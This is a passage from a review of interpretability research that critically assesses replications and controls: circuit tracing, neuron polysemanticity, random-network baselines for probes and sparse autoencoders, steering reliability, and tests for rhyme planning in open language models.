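Researchers can also test a new method on a circuit they already partly understand. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023), Hanna, Liu and Variengien found that certain MLP neurons in GPT-2 small together lower the scores of end years before the start year and raise those of later ones. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* used a CLT on the same task and model to test whether Anthropic's tracing method would find the same mechanism.

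Goodfire trained a CLT with 589,824 features and wrote its own version of the tracing code. It traced one prompt, "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", and selected the features that had the largest influence on the most likely answers. It then varied the start year across about 100 prompts and recorded how much each feature raised or lowered every possible end year.

Some of the results were familiar from the 2023 work. Several influential features in later layers favour large numbers, and in ordinary text they become active just before the larger numbers in a sequence. Other features had no obvious counterpart in that work. One, ranked 14th of 137, favours small numbers, which is the wrong direction for this task. Another favours even end years after odd start years, and is also active on the "and" in "pros and cons". A third contributes only when the start year is exactly 11.

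The highest-ranked feature for the answer "18" was especially puzzling, because it promotes 62 as an end year even when the start year is 90. Goodfire calls the reason unclear and suspects that features behave differently in isolation. Part of the answer lies in the formula it used. For a single feature, the measured effect has the form

effect(start, end) = activation(start) × weight(end)

The start year can make the feature stronger or turn it off, but it can't change the point at which the feature begins to favour later years, so no single feature could pass this test for "greater than". A sum of features could pass if, for instance, one favours end years above 30 whenever the start year is below 30, another does the same at 60, and so on. The narrow features that Goodfire compares to special-case lookups may be parts of such a sum.

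The direct check would be to add up the contributions of all the features and see whether the comparison appears. Goodfire instead shows hand-picked features one by one, and it did not switch any of them off to see whether the model's answers changed, so its verdict that the results "replicate and validate" the method is generous. The results do show that a CLT can find relevant features without the laborious experiments of the 2023 paper. It is unclear whether GPT-2 itself uses a feature for opposites here or the CLT introduced it by splitting up the computation differently. Goodfire suggests that choosing features across many prompts might remove the distracting ones and leave a cleaner circuit.

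### Neurons with several unrelated meanings

The most recent case concerns evidence from *Zoom In* (2020), in which Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues studied the image-recognition network InceptionV1. The paper described a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Such neurons came to be called polysemantic, and they were a large part of why researchers turned to SAEs.

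In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that he and his coauthors had misread their evidence. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, he now thinks one neuron was responding to a V shape common to cats and cars. He also withdraws the original reading of the circuit that introduced the idea of superposition, in which a car detector seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. On that reading, the network stored "car" in the dog neurons for later neurons to recover. Cammarata says no later neuron reads that combination, that it was the only example he ever saw, and that to his knowledge nobody has published a second.

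He also retrained the network with newer architectural improvements, keeping the same size and training data. The share of last-layer neurons that he could easily interpret rose from almost none to between 99% and 100%. Because the number of neurons stayed the same, this is good evidence that a shortage of neurons did not make the original ones hard to interpret. But the result depends on what he counts as interpretable, and his re-reading is not independent because he co-wrote the original study.

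The claim about language models is bolder and less settled. Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's range) have one main job, and another 7% or so have two related jobs. In 2023, an OpenAI project he started estimated that about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable, by its most generous measure. Better tools, newer models and a different definition of one job could each explain some of the difference. Cammarata describes, for example, a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself". He calls such growth recursive generalisation and counts the offshoots as related, but a stricter judge might count several jobs. He accepts that his 90% figure depends on such choices and is only a rough guide.

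Other researchers were divided. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford, a coauthor of the reply to Makelov and colleagues, considered the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture.

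In November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reported more detailed measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many MLPs (the "experts"). Silencing the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations on each pass raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron. From the description alone, a judge model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage, though the comparison was with random text, and passages on a similar topic would be a harder test. Tigges and colleagues, who include Cammarata, accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

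An outside check of the sparsity result, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), appeared within three weeks. It kept the 2.9% limit and measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to stay within it. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. inneratom-ai also found that Goodfire had left one always-on expert out of the cut. With that expert counted, the original model kept about 18% of its active neurons, not the 7.8% that the headline figure implied.

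That correction is useful, but the counts don't fully support the title. A larger model may use more neurons because it represents more things, and each neuron could still have one clear function. The fixed percentage also makes the limit tighter for models with lower loss. A 2.9% limit allows an increase of 0.087 on a loss of 3.0 but only 0.058 on a loss of 2.0, so some of the growth in the count may come from the tighter limit.

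Shone and Dunlap (2026) came closer to the question of meaning in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. Shone did the work as an Anthropic fellow and Dunlap is at Anthropic, so neither is at Goodfire. They used the J-lens to study what neurons in the open model Llama 3.1 8B add to the output, whereas earlier work was mostly about what makes neurons fire. One neuron promotes the word "John" both on a prompt about a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged only by the prompts it fires on, it looks like a textbook case of polysemanticity.

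In their samples, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers. Facts were spread over many neurons, as critics of neuron-level work had said, and making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many of them. But the neurons involved generally stood for concepts related to that fact.

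The 1% figure is consistent with the older observation that neurons fire on unrelated inputs, as the "John" neuron does. A neuron always writes the same vector, scaled or reversed, so its output was likely to look more uniform than its inputs. The new finding is that this vector rarely blends two unrelated concepts, at least when read with the J-lens. That may be the property that matters for predicting how a neuron will affect an answer, but predicting when it will fire still requires the whole list of inputs.

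*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) had already provided support for working with neurons in January. It repeated one of Anthropic's CLT case studies using the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B and obtained analogous results without a trained dictionary. These results do not rule out superposition. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but not in the MLP neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would create too much interference. If Linsefors is right, the evidence for readable neurons and the case for superposition concern different parts of the model.

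Nobody outside Goodfire has yet checked the 90% estimate itself. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to do so.

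## Missing controls: from saliency maps to sparse autoencoders

A strong way to test an interpretability method with little compute is to run it on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. If the method finds a "Texas" feature there, then finding one in a trained network is poor evidence that the network learned it. Making a random network takes a few lines of code and no training, so the test suits small teams.

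Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues made this test well known with *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). A saliency map highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered most when a network classified an image. In the simplest version, each pixel's brightness is the size of ∂(score)/∂(pixel), which measures how much a small change in that pixel affects the network's score for a class. Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and redrew the maps. Some methods' maps changed a great deal, but others hardly changed because those methods mostly trace edges in the image. A map that outlines a bird can therefore seem to explain the answer "bird" even when the network can no longer recognise one.

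### Probes for truth

Later work on "truth" probes ran into a similar problem. In 2022, Burns, Ye and colleagues proposed a way to find out what a language model takes to be true without giving the probe any correct answers. Each yes-or-no question appears twice, once answered "Yes" (x⁺) and once answered "No" (x⁻). The probe p gives each version a probability of being true, and training minimises

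[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term makes the two probabilities add up to one, and the second stops the probe from assigning 0.5 to everything. Neither term depends on which answer is true. Suppose half of the questions end with the word "banana" and half with "shed". A probe that assigns probability 1 to "Yes" on every banana question and to "No" on every shed question has zero loss, whatever the correct answers are.

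Farquhar and colleagues proved in 2023 that a probe can reach a low loss by tracking an arbitrary property. When they added irrelevant words to real prompts, the probes often learned to detect those words instead of the answers. Levinstein and Herrmann ran a simpler check the same year and found that probes that did well on plain statements failed on their negations. A model may still represent truth internally, but a low loss doesn't show that a probe has found that representation.

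### What a sparse autoencoder optimises

The same objection applies to SAEs. An SAE's encoder computes the feature strengths z = ReLU(Wx + b) from an activation x, where ReLU sets negative values to zero, and its decoder rebuilds x as Dz. The training objective given earlier rewards only accurate reconstruction and using few features. Many newer SAEs drop the ‖z‖₁ penalty and keep only the k strongest features, a design called TopK. Both versions use the model only as the source of x. The objective does not depend on what the model does with x afterwards, so a researcher could train an SAE on any collection of vectors.

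An early outside replication was encouraging. Anthropic's first SAE paper, in 2023, studied a transformer with one layer, and Neel Nanda soon repeated the work on another one-layer model and published the code and trained SAEs. Of the first eight ordinary features Nanda examined, six seemed interpretable. (About 92% of the ordinary features drew on many neurons at once, which bears on the later dispute over neurons.)

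The replication also found that about 60% of the features were active on fewer than one token in 10,000, whereas in one of Anthropic's SAEs only 7% were that rare and another 4% never fired. Almost all of Nanda's rare features had nearly the same encoder direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.95 to their average, although their decoder directions were scattered. Removing the rare features lowered the SAE's reconstruction score only from 92% to 91%. Nanda couldn't work out what the shared direction meant.

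To test whether the rare features were an accident of training, Nanda trained a second SAE from a different random seed, which sets the initial weights. The second SAE also had a cluster of rare features, and they pointed in nearly the same direction as those in the first (cosine similarity 0.96). Nanda took this as a sign that the direction reflected something real in the model. A commenter suggested that these were useless features that would eventually stop firing, because the sparsity penalty pushes every useless feature to fire as rarely as possible and might push them all in the same direction. If the commenter was right, two SAEs can learn nearly the same direction even when it represents no concept.

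### Two seeds, two dictionaries

For ordinary features, the worry is the opposite, that two SAEs may not agree enough. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on one MLP of Pythia 160M. Both saw the same data in the same order and differed only in their seed. An SAE's features come in no particular order, so they used an algorithm that pairs each feature with a unique partner in the other SAE to maximize the average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for both.

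By that standard, the two SAEs shared 42% of their features. A larger pair, with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. The proportion of unshared features fell slowly as more SAEs were trained. With nine seeds, about 35% of an SAE's features still appeared in none of the other eight. Some of the unshared features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity with a score of 0.87. Its partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10, so anyone who trained only that SAE would have missed the feature.

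These figures are still far above chance. Pythia 160M's activations have 768 dimensions, and if feature directions were uniformly random, the best match among 32,768 candidates would have a similarity of about 0.15. So the SAEs do pick up structure in the activations. But the result undermines the hope of a complete list of the model's features, in which someone could find every feature related to deception, for example. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating an SAE as one of several useful ways to divide up the activations.

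Agreement was lower for larger SAEs and higher after longer training. SAEs with the older ‖z‖₁ penalty agreed more than TopK ones, and earlier studies of small SAEs on GPT-2 had found over 90% of features in common. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed, which may partly explain why a study was able to match features between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2.

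### Features in networks that have learned nothing

Even perfect agreement between seeds would not show that the features came from the model's training. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by training SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of the same models. In some versions they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In others they kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer. They also used the weights Pythia's developers had saved before training began.

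They sampled 100 features from each SAE. Llama 3.1 70B wrote a description of each feature from passages that activated it, then used the description to judge whether marked words in other passages activated the feature. In Pythia 6.9B, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped. Measures of how well the SAEs reconstructed the activations were also similar in many settings.

One further comparison helps to explain why. Heap and colleagues fed the trained model fresh noise in place of each token's embedding, so that the same word had a different vector every time it appeared. Description scores dropped to nearly chance. The scoring method can therefore detect when there is nothing to describe, and a random transformer evidently doesn't count as nothing. It still gives each word a consistent vector. If x is a sparse combination Dz, then multiplying it by a random matrix R gives

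Rx = (RD)z

which is the same combination z with different directions, and an SAE can still recover it. (The real network also has non-linear steps, but a toy version with those steps kept the sparse structure too.) The features fit this account. In the untrained Pythia, one fired on "trainers" and another on "papers". A language model can easily describe a feature that fires on a single word.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference in how many different tokens activate each feature. In the trained model, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, and some of these broad features still had accurate descriptions. In the random networks, most features responded to only one or a few tokens at every depth.

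The result shows that a high average description score does not establish that an SAE has recovered something the model learned. As Heap and colleagues stress, it does not rule out that SAEs find learned features in trained models. It also leaves intact the evidence from the model's behaviour. Suppressing the "Texas" features lowers the score of "Austin" in a model that has learned the capital of Texas, whereas a random network has learned no such fact to disrupt. Trained and random networks can also look very different when researchers know in advance which concepts matter. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing transformers than from random ones.

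Anthropic's first SAE paper included a random-network control, and its description scores clearly separated the trained one-layer transformer from a random one. Heap and colleagues also saw a gap in the smallest Pythia model, but it narrowed as the models grew. Even if a method passes this control on a toy model, researchers therefore have to repeat the control at the model size where they want to use the method.

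### Random dictionaries

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. In one version they fixed the decoder at random values, so that every feature had a random direction, and trained the rest. In another they fixed the encoder's weights at random values, so that each feature responded to a random pattern. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, the feature directions could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. Each SAE took about 12 hours on one A100, an older card, or $36 even at the $3 an hour assumed earlier for an H100.

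The table gives their results for one SAE design at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The probing column shows how accurately a single feature can classify texts; guessing gets 0.50. For the editing column, they tried to change one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language people speak there.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
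| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen directions | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Soft-frozen features were also almost as easy to describe, with a score of 0.88 compared with 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. But none of the random baselines matches the trained SAE on everything, and the best probing and editing scores among them come from different baselines, so Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that the baselines "match" trained SAEs is too strong. In their significance tests across three model layers, the trained SAE was better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

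The soft-frozen SAE is also less random than it sounds. A direction d that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its random start r can still be

d = 0.8r + 0.6f

where f is any direction at right angles to r, including a learned one. So up to 36% of the direction's squared length can come from training. When they raised the limit to 0.95, which leaves room for only about 10%, editing fell to 0.68 and probing to 0.64. Mostly random directions still do surprisingly well, but the encoder that decides when to use them remains fully trained.

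The editing score averages success at changing the target fact and success at leaving other facts alone, so an edit that does nothing should get about 0.5. On Llama 3 8B, one of the random SAEs failed completely, explaining none of the variance and reaching a probing accuracy of exactly 0.50, yet its editing score was 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE. Similar editing scores are therefore weak evidence about whether random features are as good as learned ones. They do support the broader point of Korznikov and colleagues, who present their work as a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on SAEs themselves.

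Their cleanest evidence comes from artificial data with known features. They built 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 features, of which about 20 were active at a time, some far more often than others. All four SAE designs they tried explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all of them the most common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations well while missing most of the true features, at least when the features are independent, as they were in this data.

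### Against an ordinary probe

An SAE that misses many features could still be useful. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) asked whether probes work better on SAE features than on raw activations. An SAE computes its features from the same activations that an ordinary probe reads, so it can't add information about a particular text. But it has learned from a huge amount of unlabelled text which directions tend to matter, and this could help, especially when labelled examples are few or unreliable.

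They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page, and ran most of their tests on Gemma 2 9B with Gemma Scope SAEs. For each task, they picked the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them. They compared the results with those of five standard methods applied to the raw activations, including plain logistic regression.

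With dozens of SAEs to choose from, some would beat the standard methods on the test data by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues guarded against this by imagining a practitioner who picks whichever method does best on separate validation data. They then asked whether adding SAE probes to the options improved the test results.

With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, a practitioner who could also choose SAE probes picked one for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. SAE probes also gave no average improvement with as few as two training examples or with very unbalanced classes. In a direct comparison, they did no better than logistic regression when up to half of the labels were wrong. Logistic regression did better when the test texts differed from the training texts, for example when they were in another language or had cartoon characters in place of historical figures.

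Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the study, had helped create Gemma Scope, so the test is not fully independent, though they had a stake in SAEs doing well. The result covers only probing, which needs a label for the thing being detected. An SAE might still help someone who doesn't yet know what to look for. Kantamneni and colleagues tried SAEs on one exploratory task, finding faults in datasets, and got the same results with simple methods.

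### Steering that works only in places

Many public demonstrations of SAEs have involved steering. In 2024, Anthropic's researchers set a "transit infrastructure" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet to five times its usual maximum and asked the model for the best way to get to a grocery store down the street. The answer changed from "Walk" to "Walk across the bridge". The researchers also used steering to check the features' labels, which were based only on the texts that activated each feature.

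Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tried to repeat Anthropic's main results with open SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. They extracted features and steered with them, but steering depended heavily on the layer, the strength and the context, and features on similar themes were hard to tell apart. They conclude that the method produces compelling demonstrations but often lacks the reliability that safety-critical uses would need. Because they couldn't use Claude, they tested whether the results generalise to another model, and they acknowledge assuming that different models learn similar features. Anthropic's largest SAE had about 34 million features, and steering with it may have been either more or less fragile than with the Llama SAEs.

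A few months after Anthropic's critics began to report poor steering results, *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) offered an explanation that also accounts for much of this fragility. Some features mainly detect something in the input, and others mainly affect the output. For example, a feature in layer 8 of a Gemma 2 model fires on the word "primary". Steering with it moderately had no visible effect on the topic, and steering harder made the model repeat "school", as though "primary" had just appeared. A feature in layer 22 promotes the word "hair", and steering with it at the right strength produced a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

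Arad and colleagues measure the difference with an output score. They use the logit lens to list the 20 words that a feature's direction favours most. Then they steer strongly with the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and check how far the most favoured of those words has risen. This takes one run of the model per feature. They tested 100 features from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Features in the first half of the layers mostly had output scores near zero, and high scores appeared mainly in the last third. Few features scored highly both for detecting a concept and for affecting the output, so a label based on what activates a feature poorly predicts what steering with it will do.

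Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.9 roughly doubled the number of relevant words in the steered text, from about 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4 per passage. As a control, Arad and colleagues also kept equally small random sets of features. This made no significant difference, so the gain did not come from having fewer features.

They also report a two- to threefold improvement on AxBench, a benchmark on which SAEs had done badly. Much of that came from somewhere other than the filter:

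| Method on Gemma 2 9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, Arad and colleagues, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, Arad and colleagues, with filter | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA, a light form of retraining | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The filter improved scores over the unfiltered results by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31, but asking the model was still about twice as effective as the best SAE result. Filtering also helps a user only if a good feature remains for the concept they care about.

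The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Ronge and colleagues saw steering fail in many layers and at many strengths, as Arad and colleagues' results predict. Careful selection makes SAEs more useful for steering, but it weakens steering as a check on labels. If researchers keep only the features that steer well, successful steering no longer shows that SAE features in general mean what their labels suggest. It is also still unclear how best to select features. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour are not the best choice for steering, and that other features pointing in a similar direction to a probe often work about as well. A direct control would be to steer with random features at the same strength, and the rhyme-planning replication used random controls of this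 kind.

### The dead salmon and its remedy

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. A standard analysis found parts of the salmon's brain that appeared to respond. The scan measured so many locations that some would pass the usual threshold by chance, and the analysis did not correct for this. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that saliency maps, probes, sparse autoencoders and some circuit-finding methods have produced results of the same kind, since researchers have used each of them to get plausible explanations from random networks.

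The proposed remedy turns the random-network control into a statistical test. A researcher runs the full analysis on the trained network and on B randomised copies, and records a score T each time, such as a probe's accuracy. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random copies with T at least as high) / (B + 1)

If the trained network beats each of 20 random copies, p is 1/21, or about 0.048. The test doesn't require retraining the model, and some kinds of randomisation need only one run per copy.

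The paper applies this to three probing tasks, with 100 random copies for each. Probes on every layer of BERT, an older language model, detected whether a film review was positive much better than chance. But no layer did significantly better than the same layer in the random copies, probably because an average of random word vectors still records which words a review contains, and words like "awful" and "superb" are enough to classify most reviews. When the task was to identify parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random copies.

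A third test concerned a claim that language models contain a map of the world. Probes on Pythia 160M predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the last layer, while the trained layers did slightly better than the random ones at first and clearly better by the end. The claim survived, but most of the map was already present before the first layer. The random copies kept the trained embeddings, so the comparison shows only what the later layers add. A claim about what training adds as a whole would need a control that randomises the embeddings too.

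Twenty copies would be too few for anyone who tests many layers, because testing more layers requires a stricter threshold to avoid false positives like those in the salmon study. BERT has 12 layers, and the simplest correction for 12 tests requires p to be at most 0.05/12. The smallest possible p is 1/(B + 1), where B is the number of random copies, so no layer could pass with the paper's 100 copies, and the researcher would need at least 239.

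Failing the test also doesn't prove that information is absent. Trained BERT may well represent sentiment in ways that a probe on averaged activations can't distinguish from a list of words. Nor does passing the test prove an explanation right, because several incompatible explanations may beat a random network. The paper gives a minimal example. A model copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, to two internal units A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. Disabling either unit leaves every answer correct, so the remaining one looks like the whole mechanism. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't decide between them, since the two are the same size.

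Intervening on one unit at a time shows which explanation is right. If the researcher sets A to 1 while X is 0, the model outputs 1, whereas it would output 0 if only B mattered. Setting B to 1 likewise rules out the explanation that only A matters, leaving only the circuit with both units. The needed interventions are easy to identify in this example because it is so small. Finding them is usually the hard part in a large network with many overlapping routes to the same answer.

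## Planning in rhymed poetry: a closed-model claim tested on small open models

In a 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic used interventions to argue that the model picks a rhyme before it writes the line that ends with it. Outsiders cannot repeat the experiment on Claude, so several teams have looked for the same mechanism in open models. Most of those models carry information about the rhyme forward from the first line, but apparently through a different mechanism.

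### What Anthropic reported

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude for a rhyming couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A model could produce the second line by improvising, writing most of it and finding a rhyme only at the end, or by planning, choosing "rabbit" first and then writing a line that leads to it.

When the researchers traced Claude's choice of "rabbit" back through the model, they found important parts of the circuit at the line break, which Claude processes as a token. There, features for the rhyme sound activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" before Claude had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected Claude to improvise the line instead of planning its rhyme.

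To test this, they suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and injected a "green" feature at one position after another. The ending changed only when they intervened at the line break. Suppressing "rabbit" also changed the middle of the line, giving "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the planned word seemed to shape the words before it. In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting "rabbit" or "green" made Claude end the line with that word in 70% of cases.

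However, the position test covers only one poem, and the team found features for a planned word in about half of the poems they investigated. Their CLT may have missed such features in the other poems, or Claude may not always plan. Steering strengths and baselines are missing, and it is somewhat unclear what counted as a success, since one line shown for the "rabbit" injection ends in "a timid hare". Lindsey and colleagues describe their case studies as existence proofs, which show that a mechanism operates in some contexts but not how common it is.

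### Which parts hold in small models

Jacopin split the result into three claims:

1. The intervention works at only one position.
2. That position is the line break.
3. Features for the planned word are active there before the model writes the line.

The first claim alone is compatible with improvisation. The other two are what make the result evidence of planning.

Jacopin tested seven model-CLT combinations, using four small models (0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters) and six sets of CLTs. In a typical prompt, the third line of a poem ends in "about" and the fourth stops just before its last word. Jacopin suppressed features for the natural rhyme and injected a feature for "around", at one position at a time.

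In all seven combinations, the injected word became more likely at only one position, so the first claim generalised. In six of them that position was the last token of the prompt, and in the seventh it was the one before. A wider set of 444 pairings of a prompt with an injected feature included 247 with a detectable effect, and all 247 peaked at the last token. (Jacopin had earlier presented a similar result as a replication of Anthropic's planning site, in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026), but has since corrected this.)

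There is a simple reason why the last token stands out. The model scores each candidate word w by u_w · x, where x is the final state at the last position and u_w is the word's unembedding vector. Adding a direction d with strength s at that position therefore changes the score by roughly

s (u_w · d)

if later layers leave d alone. Jacopin chose features whose directions resemble the unembedding vectors of rhyme words, so this product is large by construction. At any earlier position, attention heads would have to carry the change forward before it could affect the next word.

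Random features had their effect in much the same place. Jacopin drew ten for each of three combinations, and 25 of the 30 raised the probability of their top word most at the last token. But none made that word more than 0.3% likely, far below what the rhyme features reached in Gemma and Llama. So the position of the effect is weak evidence about rhyme, although its size depends on the features.

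The results did not support the other two claims. Steering at a line break never raised the target word's probability to more than 3.3 times the level at ordinary positions. Features pointing to the upcoming rhyme also weren't concentrated at line breaks. In Gemma, they made up 0% of the active features there, compared with 0.28% in the middle of lines.

Jacopin's search for features limits what this can show. Anthropic worked backwards from a word the model had chosen, which can reveal features that help to prepare for that word. Jacopin looked for features that write a rhyme word to the output, which favours those that make the model say the word immediately. Jacopin says no tool can compute attribution graphs for these CLTs on consumer hardware. But circuit-tracer can trace Gemma 2 2B on such hardware, at least with per-layer transcoders, so a search closer to Anthropic's may be possible.

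### Letting the model write the whole line

A prompt that stops just before the rhyme leaves the model almost nothing to plan. Jacopin therefore also cut the poems off at the line break after the third line, steered the models at that point, and let them write the whole fourth line.

The intervention strongly affected the first word of the line instead of the rhyme word it was meant to change. In Gemma 2 2B, the injected word "around" opened 703 of 720 steered lines and none of the 720 unsteered ones. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which still rhymes with "about". In Llama 3.2 1B, the injected word likewise opened 470 of 540 lines.

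In Gemma, the number of lines ending in a rhyme for "around" rose with steering from 21 to 38 of 720, but this count includes lines that end in the injected word itself. Without those, the rise is from 17 to 23, which could easily be chance. Jacopin also reports stricter counts in which steering appears to reduce such rhymes, from 20 to 4 or even to 0. These counts exclude any line in which "around" comes before the last word. Since about 98% of the steered lines open with "around", the stricter counts discard nearly all of them and can't show that steering removes rhymes. They don't affect the main result, which is that steering at the line break changed the start of the line but not its rhyme.

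Jacopin's patching experiment is more convincing because it doesn't depend on the feature search. It uses two poems that are identical up to the last word of the third line, where they set up different rhymes. Jacopin copied the model's state at the line break, at every layer, from the first poem into the second, then had the model write the fourth line. If the state at the line break contained the planned rhyme, the new line should often use the first poem's rhyme. It did in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 of 1,260 without the patch (p = 0.12).

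The states at the line break differed between the two poems, so information about the third line's last word had reached that position. Gemma didn't seem to use that information for the rhyme. However, the test could miss a minor role for the line break, because later positions can still read the original rhyme word directly, and its influence could mask that of the copied state.

Jacopin describes the second and third claims as "not recovered" rather than "refuted". The composition test could have detected an effect anywhere near Anthropic's 70%, but not one below about 1–6%, depending on the model. The patching test covers only Gemma 2 2B, because Llama rarely rhymed on the poems that test requires. Above all, none of the tests involves Claude. Small models may improvise where larger ones plan, in which case both studies could be right.

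### Is scale the explanation?

Scale is a natural explanation for a null result in small models. But unless someone tests models of increasing size, the same explanation can be used to dismiss almost any failed replication.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) tested for planning in Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They count a model as planning only if it has an internal representation that causes it to produce a particular later word (forward planning) and also makes it write words that lead up to that word (backward planning).

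Their simplest task was to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". A model has to anticipate "accountant" to choose "an" over "a". The two smallest models always chose "a", and only the 14-billion-parameter model reliably chose "an" when it was correct. Features for the planned word were active before the article, and switching them off made the larger models get "an" wrong more often. Making those features five times stronger corrected many of the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models' errors. On this task, planning does seem to grow with scale, although the plan extends only one word beyond the article.

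The evidence from couplets is much weaker. Steering the rhyme features at the end of the first line made the two largest models produce the new rhyme about 40% of the time. Hanna and Ameisen then removed the last word from lines written with and without steering, and had the steered model complete both. It produced the new rhyme about equally often for each, which suggests that the steered lines had not been written to lead up to it. Jacopin cites this work as reproducing rhyme planning with CLTs, but it used per-layer transcoders and found little backward planning in couplets.

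The work was not independent either, since Ameisen co-wrote both Anthropic's methods paper and the poetry study. The couplet result is still credible because it goes against what Anthropic had reported for Claude.

In *What's the plan?* (2026), Maar, Paperno and colleagues used a simpler method on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's activations over lines ending in one rhyme, subtracted the average for another, and added the difference to its activations at a single token. They put the computing cost at $600–800 on their page on Manifund, a research funding site. In a comment there, coauthor Neel Nanda says it is useful to show that very simple techniques can reproduce results from "very fancy techniques". This study is not fully independent either, since another coauthor, Callum McDougall, also coauthored the Anthropic study.

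Steering at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model. That alone doesn't show planning, because steering there is much like replacing the word in the prompt, which would also change the rhyme in a model that looked back for one only at the end of the second line. Maar and colleagues therefore removed the first line and the final word of the second, and asked the model to complete what was left, such as "And stood for years, enduring every". Every model produced the original rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words in the second line already favoured it. When they did the same with steered lines, the models produced the new rhyme about as often. This makes it less likely that the result came only from the two lines sharing a topic.

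They conclude that implicit planning is universal and starts at 1 billion parameters. Hanna and Ameisen are more sceptical about couplets, but the two tests differ. One measures whether the line alone makes the rhyme more likely, and the other whether it does so when steering is already pushing the model towards that rhyme. A weak tendency could show up in the first test but not in the second.

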